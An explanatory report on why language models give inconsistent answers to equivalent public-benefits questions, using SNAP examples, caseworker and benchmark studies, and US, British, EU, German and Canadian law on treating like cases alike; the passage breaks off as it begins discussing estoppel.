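# Consistent AI answers to equivalent benefits questions: the legal duty, the tests and the fixes

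## How people get benefits answers from language models

Public benefits are payments and services that governments provide to people who meet certain legal conditions. They include food assistance, health cover, state pensions and disability payments. The conditions are long and full of exceptions, so people who need a benefit usually ask the agency's phone line, a charity or a relative how it works. Many now ask a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes replies to what people type. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

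Two people in the same circumstances can get different answers from the same model because one writes formally and the other in dialect, or because one mentions a legally irrelevant detail. Sometimes they get different answers even when they type exactly the same sentence. This hardly matters for restaurant tips, but people can lose money or miss a deadline because of a wrong answer about benefits.

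The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) is a good example of a program people ask language models about. Roughly 36 million Americans receive SNAP benefits (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). Federal law sets most of the rules, and each state runs its own application process.

### The stages of a case

People deciding whether applying is worth the trouble get answers from websites, hotlines, food banks and, increasingly, chatbots, all before the agency knows about their case. If someone applies for SNAP, the state normally decides within 30 days, according to the eligibility page of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program. In that time the applicant completes an interview and provides proof of what she declared. If the state approves her, she receives benefits back to the date of her application.

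A state eligibility worker usually answers questions at the interview and also handles the decision. Nonprofit caseworkers help people fill in the forms and gather the documents, often for a dozen programmes at once. According to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *Income Requirements* page, the state's decision notice gives the reason for a refusal or, for an approval, the amount and the number of months before the household must reapply. The household must report some changes in its circumstances during those months and renew before they end. Anyone who disagrees with a decision has 90 days to ask for a fair hearing, in which an official reviews the facts.

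Many people are refused benefits without failing an eligibility test. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* describes research on about a decade of one state's records, which found that the state denied 35% of new applications and 32% of renewals for procedural reasons, because the family did not get through the process. Useful advice is therefore often about paperwork. Guarino notes in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that someone who missed a periodic report may be able to send it late instead of filing a new application. Advice about appeals is useful too, because agencies get many refusals wrong. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites a figure of 44% for SNAP denials.

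### Where the language model sits

Someone with a benefits question may ask a general chatbot. The benefits agency has no part in that conversation and no record of it. The chatbot's reply draws on its training data and perhaps on a web search, which can return an official page, a page for the wrong state, or an outdated forum post.

An official assistant is on the agency's own website, and its designers try to restrict it to government guidance. The British government's GOV.UK Chat is one such project. Mississippi has had an assistant named MISSI since 2017, and StateTech (2026) reports that an OpenAI model now powers it. The same article cites a count by the association of state chief information officers, in which fewer than a quarter of states have deployed AI chatbots at scale and nearly half are in the early stages. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*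 (2026) describes states adding chatbots for Medicaid eligibility questions, and a SNAP eligibility checker in Florida's 2027 budget.

The best count for SNAP is older. *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2024) examined 56 state and territorial SNAP websites and found chatbots on 11. Four offered Spanish, and only Montana's could do a first eligibility screening. Most could not handle nuance and gave a general message about SNAP instead, and some could not tell a "when" question from a "how" question. That sounds more like keyword matching than a current language model, so the audit is weak evidence about what states are installing now.

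People can also misunderstand what an official assistant does. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes Wanda, an assistant for WIC, the nutrition programme for women, infants and children. Nearly half of the people who used Wanda believed they were starting their application.

The remaining arrangement puts a trained person between the model and the claimant. Nava, a public benefit corporation, built a chatbot for nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles. The tool gives the caseworker a short written answer with direct citations from SNAP policy documents (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in social services*). The caseworker then decides what to tell the client.

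### One question, two answers

Denise is an invented claimant. She is 44, lives alone, has no disability, and works 28 hours a week in a shop for $1,710 a month before tax. Her state applies the federal income limit unchanged, as Arkansas does according to its Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* guide. In November 2026 she asks a chatbot whether she can get food stamps.

One possible reply puts the monthly limit for a single person at $1,696 and concludes that Denise earns too much. Another puts it at $1,729 and suggests that she apply. USDA's eligibility page gives $1,696 for October 2025 to September 2026, and its memorandum to the states, *SNAP – Fiscal Year 2027 Cost-of-Living Adjustments* (2026), raised the limit to $1,729 from 1 October 2026. Denise passes the gross income test under the new limit, so the first reply is wrong.

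Which reply she gets depends on several things that have nothing to do with her entitlement.

**The prompt** is all the text that goes into the model, consisting of her message and any instructions the operator has placed before it. The model computes its reply from all of this text, so a different wording can produce a different reply. Sometimes the difference is legitimate, because the wording leaves out a fact that matters. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* tested many models on one real question, whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can be eligible for SNAP. The basic federal limit is $3,000 for most households, but most states have adopted a rule that lets them set a higher one. If the prompt doesn't name the state, the question has no single right answer, and a model that guesses can answer differently each time.

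Chat products send the conversation history to the model with each new message. If Denise asks about enrolling in college and later asks about SNAP in the same chat, the model may apply the program's restriction on students, even though she is not a student.

**Random sampling.** A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so lowering the temperature favors the likelier tokens. Suppose a reply has reached "With that income, you" and only two continuations are possible, "may" at 70% and "don't" at 30%. At temperature 1, three people in ten get "don't". At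 0.5, about 16 in a hundred do, and at 0 the software always takes "may". An early draw strongly affects the rest of the reply because everything after it has to continue from the words already there.

Setting the temperature to 0 does nothing about differences in how questions are worded, and the setting isn't always available. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of models applying eligibility rules, could set it to 0 for Anthropic's Claude models but couldn't control it for OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

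**Document retrieval.** Many assistants first search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. Nava's tool compares the question with sections of policy documents that run to thousands of pages. It uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "What's the SNAP income limit?" may bring up the income table, while "I only get 28 hours, can I get stamps?" may bring up the work requirement. If the collection contains income tables for two different years, a small change in wording could determine which one reaches the model.

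Gosciak and colleagues found this variety while preparing their experiment. They put 89 SNAP questions to two OpenAI models at four temperatures, from 0 to 1.5, and got a realistic correct answer to every question and a usable incorrect one to 35 of them. This shows that one question can easily get both right and wrong answers. The 35 out of 89 isn't an error rate, because they chose questions for which a correct answer was available. Some of the variation also came from switching models.

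### What the wrong answer costs

Denise should receive $58 a month if her rent and utilities come to $900. The state subtracts 20% of her wages ($342) and a standard deduction of $217, which leaves $1,151. It then subtracts the part of her rent and utilities that exceeds half of that income, which is $324.50. Her net income is therefore $826.50, under the limit of $1,330. Her benefit is the maximum for one person, $306, minus 30% of her net income, rounded up to $248.

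If she gets the reply with the old limit, she probably never applies. The agency then has no reason to send a notice she could appeal, and it never learns of the error. Benefits run from the application date, so if she hears the right figure four months later, she can't recover the $232 she has missed.

Suppose instead that she applies, the office refuses her by mistake, and she asks a chatbot what to do. If the reply explains the fair hearing and its 90-day deadline, she can still keep her original application date. She loses that chance if she follows a plausible suggestion to try again next year, because the deadline will have passed by then.

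Or suppose that the state approves Denise, and in March the shop raises her hours so that she earns $1,900. Whether she has to report the raise depends on its size and on her state. Under the State of Connecticut's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a household must report income above 130% of the poverty level by the 10th of the following month. The Kansas Department for Children and Families manual sets the same deadline and adds that failing to report most other changes does not create an overpayment. Under this rule, "You can wait until your renewal" would be correct for a small raise but wrong for Denise's. The same answer would be correct for her in Massachusetts, where the threshold is 200% of the poverty level, as MassLegalServices' *What is Simplified Reporting and when must I report changes to DTA?* explains. If Denise's state has the 130% rule and she waits, she could owe $290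 for five months of benefits.

### Errors that pass through a caseworker

Gosciak and colleagues tested whether trained advisers catch these mistakes. They built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, basing the topics on errors that federal quality reviews find in real cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two professional SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. Between May and July 2025, 125 nonprofit caseworkers each took a 45-question test. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

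The control group scored 49%. That is low, but the questions were hard by design, and guessing would have yielded 20–25%. Suggestions helped on average, and better ones helped more:

| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Gain in caseworker accuracy over the control group |
|---|---|
| 53–73% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 27 points |

Caseworkers' accuracy improved less as the chatbot approached perfect accuracy, because they often ignored its correct suggestions. Even when all its suggestions were correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

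Thirty-five questions appeared with a correct suggestion for some caseworkers and an incorrect one for others, and these results bear more directly on equal treatment. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with an incorrect one. Two clients with the same question could therefore have chances of getting good advice that differ by more than 50 percentage points, depending on whether their caseworker sees a right or wrong suggestion. Accuracy also fell on easy questions, from 75% to about 30% when the suggestion was wrong, although only four questions were in that group. Caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, as the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

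The setup was artificial because the researchers picked the most plausible wrong answers they could find and left out the policy citations that Nava's real tool provides. Caseworkers who can click through to the rule might do better, and the team is now studying whether citations help. Still, human review seems to catch only some wrong answers at best. Nava's own chatbot scored 85% on the study's multiple-choice questions. On a set of 89 questions, its score dropped to 76% when the researchers asked them without answer options, as people do in practice.

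### CitizenQuery-UK

Most claimants have no caseworker, so what matters for them is how reliable a model's direct answers are. The largest test of this comes from Britain. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduces CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about government services that a language model generated from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's website. The paper tested 11 models on up to 7,355 of the questions, using software that split each reply into single claims and checked each claim against the expected answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports) with recall (how much of the expected answer the reply covers).

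Without example answers to imitate, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. Median scores were higher, mostly above 0.9, so the typical reply was good and a minority were very bad. The paper describes this as high variance and a barrier to trust. The absolute scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku came first even though it made, on average, 16.6 more claims than the expected answers, which were only about 500 characters long. That would be unlikely unless the small model used as judge was generous in counting claims as supported. The models tested are also no longer the newest, but newer ones still fall short. In October 2026, the top score on Public Benefits Bench, a SNAP test by Vals AI, was 76.93%.

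The models almost never declined to answer, with abstention rates ranging from 0% to 1.37%. Most of those rates are hard to distinguish from zero, because the detector wrongly flagged about 0.67% of valid answers as refusals. The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice". That is only partly true for Denise, because a refusal could also leave her without an application unless it comes with a phone number or a question about the missing fact.

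"High variance" here means that scores differed from one question to another. Majithia and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and did not measure whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. The benchmark also does not test equal treatment. Each question comes with a persona that has an age group, education level, income and region, but different personas ask different questions. If pensioners' questions scored worse than students', the reason could be that pension rules are harder.

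The SNAP questions from the caseworker experiment are better suited to that purpose. The public dataset, *SNAP_scenarios* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues), contains 500 of the 770 questions and marks which client characteristics can change without changing the correct answer. In the experiment, varying the client's age or gender in this way had no significant effect on the caseworkers' accuracy.

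## Equal treatment in the law of benefits decisions

Most legal systems expect public authorities to decide like cases alike. This duty has several sources, and what a claimant has to prove depends on the source. Administrative law sets standards for how agencies reach decisions. Constitutions guarantee equality before the law, and discrimination law forbids worse treatment connected with race, disability and certain other characteristics. Judges developed these rules for human officials, in disputes over matters such as gas royalties and student visas.

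Two claimants who differ only in how they write can show how each test works. Denise, the shop worker, writes to her state's SNAP office: "I earn $1,710 a month before tax and live alone. Am I eligible?" Carol has the same job, pay and household. She writes: "its just me, they pay me 1710 before taxes, can i get stamps". Suppose a language model drafts the office's decisions, a clerk signs them, and the office approves Denise but refuses Carol.

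Refusing Carol benefits was wrong because her income is under the $1,729 limit, so she can win a fair hearing without knowing about Denise's case. The comparison matters more when a rule leaves the office a choice, such as whether to accept a late document, because then neither outcome is an error by itself. It also matters to whoever approves the system, because a hearing corrects Carol's case but doesn't change the model.

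If the model had only answered a question on the office's website, Carol would have received advice rather than a decision. The rules on decisions would then apply to her only by analogy, and liability for wrong advice is a separate matter. Discrimination law, however, covers services as well as decisions.

### Like cases in American administrative law

The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. *Independent Petroleum Ass'n of America v. Babbitt* (1996), a D.C. Circuit federal appeals judgment about natural gas royalties, is often cited for what this means for similar cases.

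The D.C. Circuit has held that an agency must treat "functionally indistinguishable" cases consistently, and called this "the very meaning of the arbitrary and capricious standard". An agency may still treat similar cases differently if it has a legitimate reason. The case concerned the royalties that the Interior Department collects when companies extract gas from federal and tribal land. Some gas buyers had contracts that required them to pay for gas whether or not they took it. After another court ruled against it, the department accepted that it could charge no royalty on such a payment until the buyer took gas in return. It still charged royalties on the lump sums that buyers paid to get out of these contracts. The D.C. Circuit found no relevant difference between the two kinds of payment, because the lump sums did not pay for any gas that left the ground.

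The word "functionally" helps Carol because the court compared the payments only in respects that bear on royalties. It gave no weight to the fact that only one kind followed a negotiation. SNAP's gross income test depends on income and household size, so those are what to compare. The office would then need a legitimate reason for refusing her. Even if it asked the model to generate one, an honest reason would have to rest on a difference between the files, which differ only in wording.

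The same court has applied the rule to exceptions and procedural rules. Under *Westar Energy*, an agency that makes an exception for one party must do the same in a similar case or "point to a relevant distinction". In *Edwin Lamb Hooper v. National Transportation Safety Board*, the board had accepted some late briefs without good cause, and the court called uneven enforcement of a procedural rule arbitrary and capricious.

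*Brick v. Andrus* is closer to Carol's situation. The Interior Department had rejected an offer because the applicant had not filled in an entry card exactly as instructed. The court noted that the regulations did not require this precision, and that a department which chooses an automatic rule must apply it consistently. It distinguished the earlier cases the government relied on because the cards in those cases had left out required information. A benefits assistant likewise needs to distinguish a message that omits the claimant's income, which leaves the office unable to decide, from one that gives the income in slang.

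Carol would face two difficulties with this line of cases. First, the Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, but states run SNAP and Medicaid, so she would have to rely on her own state's law of judicial review. Many states use a similar standard, but she would need to check. Second, a statement from one part of an agency may not bind the whole agency. In the royalty case, an associate director had announced the policy in a letter to companies, and the D.C. Circuit held that the letter was not a rule because its author had no power to bind the department. A federal district court later said in *Genesis Health Ventures v. Sebelius* (2011) that a lower part of an agency cannot bind its highest level. If Denise's favorable answer had come from a website chatbot, Carol could hardly claim that it bound the agency.

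### Written standards for welfare

The federal Constitution forbids states to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and courts have treated welfare payments as protected by this clause. In *White v. Roughton* (1976), the Seventh Circuit applied the clause to an official who had no written rules. Vaughn Roughton ran an Illinois township's general assistance program, which used local taxes to support needy residents. Leon White had received food orders for five separate weeks in 1974 when the help stopped without notice, and Roughton's records did not show why. Roughton refused another applicant, Beatrice Silagy, partly because he and his staff couldn't understand her application.

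Roughton admitted in court that he and his staff decided who was eligible by their "own unwritten personal standards". The Seventh Circuit held that this violated due process and that written standards are needed for the "fair and consistent application" of eligibility requirements. The trial judge had also decided for himself who deserved help, remarking that Silagy "looks like a person that could go out and get a job". The appeals court told him to review Roughton's standards instead of applying his own.

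In *Baker-Chaput v. Cammett* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire also ruled for a woman who challenged her town's lack of written welfare standards. Two years later, in *Carey v. Quern*, the Seventh Circuit found that Illinois officials had violated due process in the way they ran a clothing allowance for people on assistance in Chicago. PastPaperHero's summary of the case describes the problem as inconsistent, unguided decisions and a failure to tell recipients that the allowance existed.

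Carol's office does have written standards. Her lawyer would argue that the clerk doesn't apply them, because the clerk signs whatever the model produces, and nobody can tell from the model's billions of numerical settings what standard it applied to her. On this view, the office has gone back to unwritten standards despite its rulebook. The state would answer that Roughton had no rules to depart from, whereas Carol's office has rules and made a mistake in applying them, which a fair hearing can correct. The state's answer seems stronger for an occasional error, but it gets weaker if the office has never compared the model's drafts with the rulebook.

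### Uniform rules in SNAP, Medicaid and disability insurance

Congress has also required consistency in the programs. The Food and Nutrition Act requires the Secretary of Agriculture to set uniform national eligibility standards for SNAP and forbids states to impose any others, though the federal rules give states some options, including a higher asset limit. If Carol could show that the model refuses most people who write as she does, she could argue that the state has in effect made standard written English a condition of eligibility. One mistaken refusal would not support that argument, because it would not amount to an eligibility standard.

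Medicaid has two rules of this kind. Under the statewideness rule, a state's Medicaid plan must be in effect throughout the state. Under the comparability rule, the state may not give one person in the main eligibility groups coverage that is lower in amount, duration or scope than another's. Both rules have exceptions, and the federal government can waive either rule. They concern the coverage people get, so they would prohibit a system from approving fewer home-care hours for Carol than for Denise on the same medical facts. Using them to challenge two counties whose chatbots give different advice would be much more speculative.

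Disability insurance shows how far an agency can standardize its decisions. Under the Social Security Act, a person is disabled if she cannot do her old job or any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Until 1978 the government relied on vocational experts, who testified in individual hearings about which jobs a claimant could do. Critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government replaced this testimony with a grid that shows whether suitable jobs exist for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

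The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) upheld the grid. Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a bad back, had persuaded the appeals court that the government must name specific jobs she could do. The Supreme Court held that her abilities had to be decided on evidence at her hearing, but that the government could settle once, by regulation, which jobs exist in the country, because the answer is the same for everyone. The Court also counted uniformity in the grid's favor.

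Campbell's hearing shows how a uniform rule can produce a wrong result when it is applied to incomplete facts. Campbell, who was born in Panama and had difficulty speaking English, told the judge that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights. The judge replied "Uh-huh" and never asked how much she could lift, although the answer could have changed her place in the grid. Justice Brennan wrote separately that a hearing judge has a duty to ask about relevant facts, and that this duty is especially urgent when the claimant has little education and limited English. The government later found Campbell disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that nobody had explored at the first hearing.

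Carol's case would be easy under this approach because she has stated her income, which is an individual fact, and the limit is a general rule that is the same for everyone. If her message had been unclear, the office should have asked her to clarify it before refusing her.

### Equal protection and the "class of one"

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. People usually invoke it as members of a group, but in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) the Supreme Court confirmed that a single person can do so. When Grace Olech asked to be connected to the municipal water supply, the village demanded a 33-foot easement across her land, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Court held that a person can sue as a "class of one" if the government intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar situation without a rational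 basis.

*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) ruled out class-of-one equal protection claims by public employees. The Court reasoned that some government decisions depend on many subjective, individual assessments, and that treating similar people differently is an accepted consequence of that discretion. Its example was a police officer who can stop one of many speeding drivers without explaining why he let the others go.

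*Engquist* is only a modest obstacle for Carol, because comparing income with a published limit involves no subjective assessment. *Olech* is a bigger one, because she must show that the difference in treatment was intentional. Nobody at the office chose to treat her worse than Denise, and the clerk probably never compared the two files. She would likely lose this claim even though the difference has no rational basis.

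### Discrimination law and the changes of 2025

Suppose Carol is Black and writes in African American English, and a test shows that the model refuses messages in this dialect more often than others. She has two possible legal theories. Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, means the agency treated her worse because of her race. Disparate impact means a practice that looks neutral burdens one racial group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the agency intended.

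The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a claimant alleging unconstitutional discrimination must prove the government intended to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), it added that awareness of a harmful effect is not enough. The government must have chosen its course at least partly because of that effect, not merely in spite of it. An agency that keeps using a model after a test shows a harmful effect does not necessarily intend to discriminate, although its inaction would be useful evidence of intent.

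Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including those run by state SNAP and Medicaid agencies. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, but federal departments had long issued regulations that prohibited disparate impact as well. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. After that, people in Carol's position depended on the federal government to act on their complaints.

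The Justice Department has removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations through a final rule that took effect on 10 December 2025 (Department of Justice, 2025). The department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims under Title VI, according to Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*. It issued the rule without inviting public comment, as Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability From Title VI* explains. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order that told all federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

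The rule amends only the Justice Department's own regulations. Most SNAP and Medicaid money comes from the Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services, which have their own Title VI regulations, so an agency has to check the current text of those. Some states also have laws that don't depend on federal enforcement. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, forbids public bodies from using methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, color, national origin or gender, and lets individuals sue. Carol's chances of successfully challenging the same model's use could therefore depend on which state she lives in.

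Federal disability law requires public bodies to make reasonable modifications for disabled people. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), a Medicaid case, the Supreme Court held that disabled people must have meaningful access to the benefit offered. Someone whose stroke or learning disability affects her writing could use these rules to challenge an assistant that misreads her messages, without having to show that anyone intended to discriminate against her.

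### Language access

A claimant who writes in Spanish relies on the Title VI ban on national-origin discrimination. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied Title VI to San Francisco schools that taught Chinese-speaking children only in English, but it did so by reading Title VI to cover discriminatory effects, an interpretation that *Sandoval* later undermined. An executive order in 2000 told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to issue guidance to the organizations they fund. A March 2025 order revoked it and made English the official language of the United States, but let agencies keep their existing services.

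Duties written into particular programs don't depend on that order. The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use bilingual staff and printed material for SNAP in areas where a substantial number of low-income people speak another language. For health programs, a 2024 Department of Health and Human Services rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation of text that is critical to someone's rights or benefits. That is practical for a leaflet, but it's hard to see how anyone could do it for a chatbot that writes a new Spanish reply every few seconds, unless the important sentences come from a set that a translator has already approved.

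If Carol had written in Spanish and been wrongly refused, her language would justify the refusal no better than her spelling. In practice, the cases differ because an agency can foresee that whole groups of people will write in Spanish and has specific statutory duties towards them, while no statute mentions people who make punctuation errors.

### British courts on rationality and policy

British courts handle the general question through rationality, which requires a decision to be one that a reasonable authority could make. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) arose from an investigation into tobacco pricing. Several companies had settled with the regulator for reduced penalties. One of them, TM Retail, asked what would happen if other companies appealed and won, and the regulator assured TM Retail that it would share the benefit. Six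 companies then appealed and won. The regulator repaid TM Retail's penalty but refused to repay Gallaher, which had received no such assurance.

The Supreme Court sided with the regulator. It held that domestic administrative law has no separate principle of equal treatment and described consistency as "a generally desirable objective, but not an absolute rule". The assurance had been a mistake, and TM Retail had relied on it but Gallaher had not. Monckton Chambers' *Gallaher v CMA Case Note* (2018) concludes that an authority that helps one party by mistake need not repeat the mistake for others.

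Carol still has an argument. As Carter, in *Public and regulatory*, reads the judgment, treating like cases alike remains a general axiom of rational behaviour, so an authority needs a valid reason for treating them differently. The court will usually respect the authority's view of what counts as valid. In Britain, Carol could argue that no reasonable authority could regard slang as a valid reason for refusing a benefit, and she should win. But if both women were over the income limit and the office had approved Denise by mistake, Carol could not demand approval too.

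She would have a stronger claim if the office had broken its own policy. In the UK Supreme Court's *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), a student from India applied to extend his visa. He had to show he had held £5,400 for 28 consecutive days, but the bank statement he sent covered only 22. It was numbered 64, so earlier ones existed, and his balance had never fallen below £11,000. The agency refused him without asking for the missing pages. Its internal policy was for caseworkers to ask for bank statements missing from a series, and to give applicants the benefit of the doubt if unsure whether the evidence existed.

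The court held the refusal unlawful. A person has a right to a decision under the authority's lawful policy, unless there is good reason to depart from it. Mandalia had not known about the policy, but he did not need to. Public Law for Everyone's *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015) welcomed the judgment because it separated this right from the older doctrine of legitimate expectation, which is ill-suited to claimants who had never heard of the promise they rely on.

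Many agencies give caseworkers similar instructions about incomplete applications. Suppose Carol's message leaves out a figure and the office's guidance tells staff to ask for missing figures. If the model asks people who write formally for the missing figure but refuses people who write as Carol does, each refusal breaches the policy. A court can compare what happened to Carol with what the guidance required, so it would not need to decide whether Carol and Denise are alike in every respect.

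The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination in Great Britain. It applies to public services as well as formal decisions, so it directly covers an official chatbot. Unlike American federal law after 2025, it gives individuals a clear claim for indirect discrimination. This occurs when a neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the authority cannot justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Protected characteristics include race, sex, age and disability, but not class or education. Section 15 also forbids unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, unless the authority can justify it in the same way. Outer Temple Chambers describes a pensioner, Mr Williams, who used section 15 to challenge a pension enhancement based on the part-time salary he earned because he could not work full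 time. He lost in the Supreme Court. A claimant whose aphasia makes her messages hard to follow would use the same section against a wrong refusal, and would find it easier to show that the treatment was unfavourable.

Public authorities must also consider equality while they plan a service. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty because it had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. A British agency that launches a benefits assistant without testing it across dialects takes a similar legal risk.

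### The EU, Germany and Canada

The European Union recognizes equal treatment as a principle in its own right. Article 20 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees equality before the law, which the EU's Court of Justice reads to mean that authorities must not treat comparable situations differently without objective justification. Article 21 forbids discrimination on many grounds, including language and social origin, so it could cover some ways of writing that American and British law don't protect. Article 41, the right to good administration, entitles people to impartial and fair handling of their affairs, a hearing before an adverse measure, and reasons for decisions.

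The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, such as the rules on social security for people who move between countries, so it does not cover most benefits cases within one country. Its Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions, although national authorities owe similar duties under general principles when they apply EU law. Where the Charter does apply, Carol would be in a comparable situation to Denise, and the office would have to justify the difference in treatment, which it could not do.

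German courts derive a more precise rule from the equality clause in Article 3 of the constitution. An authority that has regularly used its discretion in one way must treat the next similar case the same way, unless it has a factual reason to differ or changes its practice for everyone. This rule, known as the self-binding of the administration, applies only to lawful practice. Someone whose neighbor got a benefit by mistake cannot claim the same, a principle called "no equality in wrongdoing". Most German social benefits are legal entitlements, so Carol would normally sue on the statute and win without mentioning Denise. She would need the self-binding rule for a discretionary payment, such as one-off help that the office usually grants on these facts.

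In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada set out how judges review administrative decisions for reasonableness. An agency's earlier decisions don't bind it as precedents bind a court, but people may expect it to generally treat like cases alike, and the result not to depend merely on which official decides. An agency that departs from its longstanding practice has to explain why in its reasons. Under these principles, it's difficult to argue that the result may depend on which word the software picked at random while drafting. A Canadian claimant in Carol's position could object that her refusal letter doesn't explain the departure, because it doesn't mention the role her spelling played.

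### Random and patterned inconsistency

These bodies of law address different kinds of error, and a tester can measure both. Suppose she sends an assistant 1,000 pairs of messages with identical facts, one formal and one in dialect, and the answers differ in a way that matters in 100 pairs. The disagreement rate, or the share of pairs with such a difference, is 10%. If the formal writer does better in 50 of those pairs and the dialect writer in the other 50, the directional gap, or the average difference in outcome between the groups, is zero. If the formal writer does better in 90 and the dialect writer in 10, the disagreement rate is still 10% but the gap is 8 percentage points.

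In the balanced case, discrimination law offers almost no basis for a claim, because neither group does worse. But one hundred pairs of people still got different treatment for no reason, which rationality review and the American arbitrary-and-capricious standard are meant to prevent. In the lopsided case, both bodies of law apply if the dialect is closely enough tied to race, national origin or another protected characteristic. Many patterns lack such a tie. For example, most discrimination statutes don't cover worse answers to people who write very short messages or who left school early, so these claimants have to rely on the general duty of consistency.

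Random inconsistency is also hard to challenge in court. Carol never sees Denise's file. If she sends her message again, she may get a different answer, but she would probably think the office had corrected a mistake rather than that the first answer was due to chance. Differences between groups, by contrast, show up in statistics that journalists and advocacy groups can collect. An agency that measures only those differences will therefore miss the inconsistency that outsiders are least likely to find.

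### Whether individual judgment excuses the difference

Agencies have a serious argument against demanding identical answers. Benefits law often calls for judgment about a particular person, such as whether pain prevents her from working or whether she had a good excuse for missing an interview. Two careful officials can disagree without either acting unlawfully, and the US Supreme Court accepted this in *Engquist* as a normal result of discretion. British law goes further and forbids policies so rigid that they leave officials no discretion, as the UK Supreme Court repeated in Mandalia's case. Even the American disability grid applies only when it accurately describes the claimant. A system that required identical answers could treat people with different needs alike, which is also a failure of equal treatment.

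Wording can carry information too. "They only got me on 28 hours" suggests that Carol's employer may have cut her hours, which could affect a work requirement or her expected income. "I work 28 hours a week" doesn't suggest a cut. An official who notices this is right to handle the two messages differently.

In such a case, the reason for the different treatment is the cut in hours, and the wording is only evidence of it. The official should ask Carol whether her hours have changed. If they have, her case differs from Denise's and may deserve a different result. If they haven't, the two cases are alike. The judge in Campbell and the caseworker in Mandalia both failed to ask before deciding, although each had a clear sign that a relevant fact was missing.

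Discretion also requires somebody to weigh the case. When two officials disagree about a claimant's pain, each can give her reasons, and a reviewing court can examine them. A model that changes its answer because of an apostrophe, or because the software sampled a different token, hasn't weighed anything about the claimant. The argument from judgment is therefore strongest for questions with more than one defensible answer, and for those the agency must explain the answer it chose. The argument doesn't apply to Denise and Carol, because $1,710 is less than $1,729 and their question has only one correct answer, whichever dialect it is written in.

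An assistant can treat Carol and Denise equally while answering them in different styles. It may use shorter sentences for Carol and explain "gross income" to only one of them, but both replies have to give the same result and the same deadline.

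## Legal remedies for wrong advice, and the duties AI rules add

Carol could challenge her refusal because it was a decision, which came with a notice, a file and the right to a hearing. Suppose she had asked the office's chatbot first, and it had replied that she earned too much. She would get no notice, and perhaps nobody would keep a copy of the conversation. She could not appeal, because the office hadn't refused her anything. She could only complain of wrong advice, and whether that gets her any money depends on the country, the benefit and sometimes whether a human gave the advice.

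### Hansen and Richmond

Courts can apply a doctrine called estoppel between private parties. If I tell you something and you reasonably rely on it, I can't go back on it at your expense. Benefits claimants have tried for decades to use estoppel against the US federal government, with almost no success.

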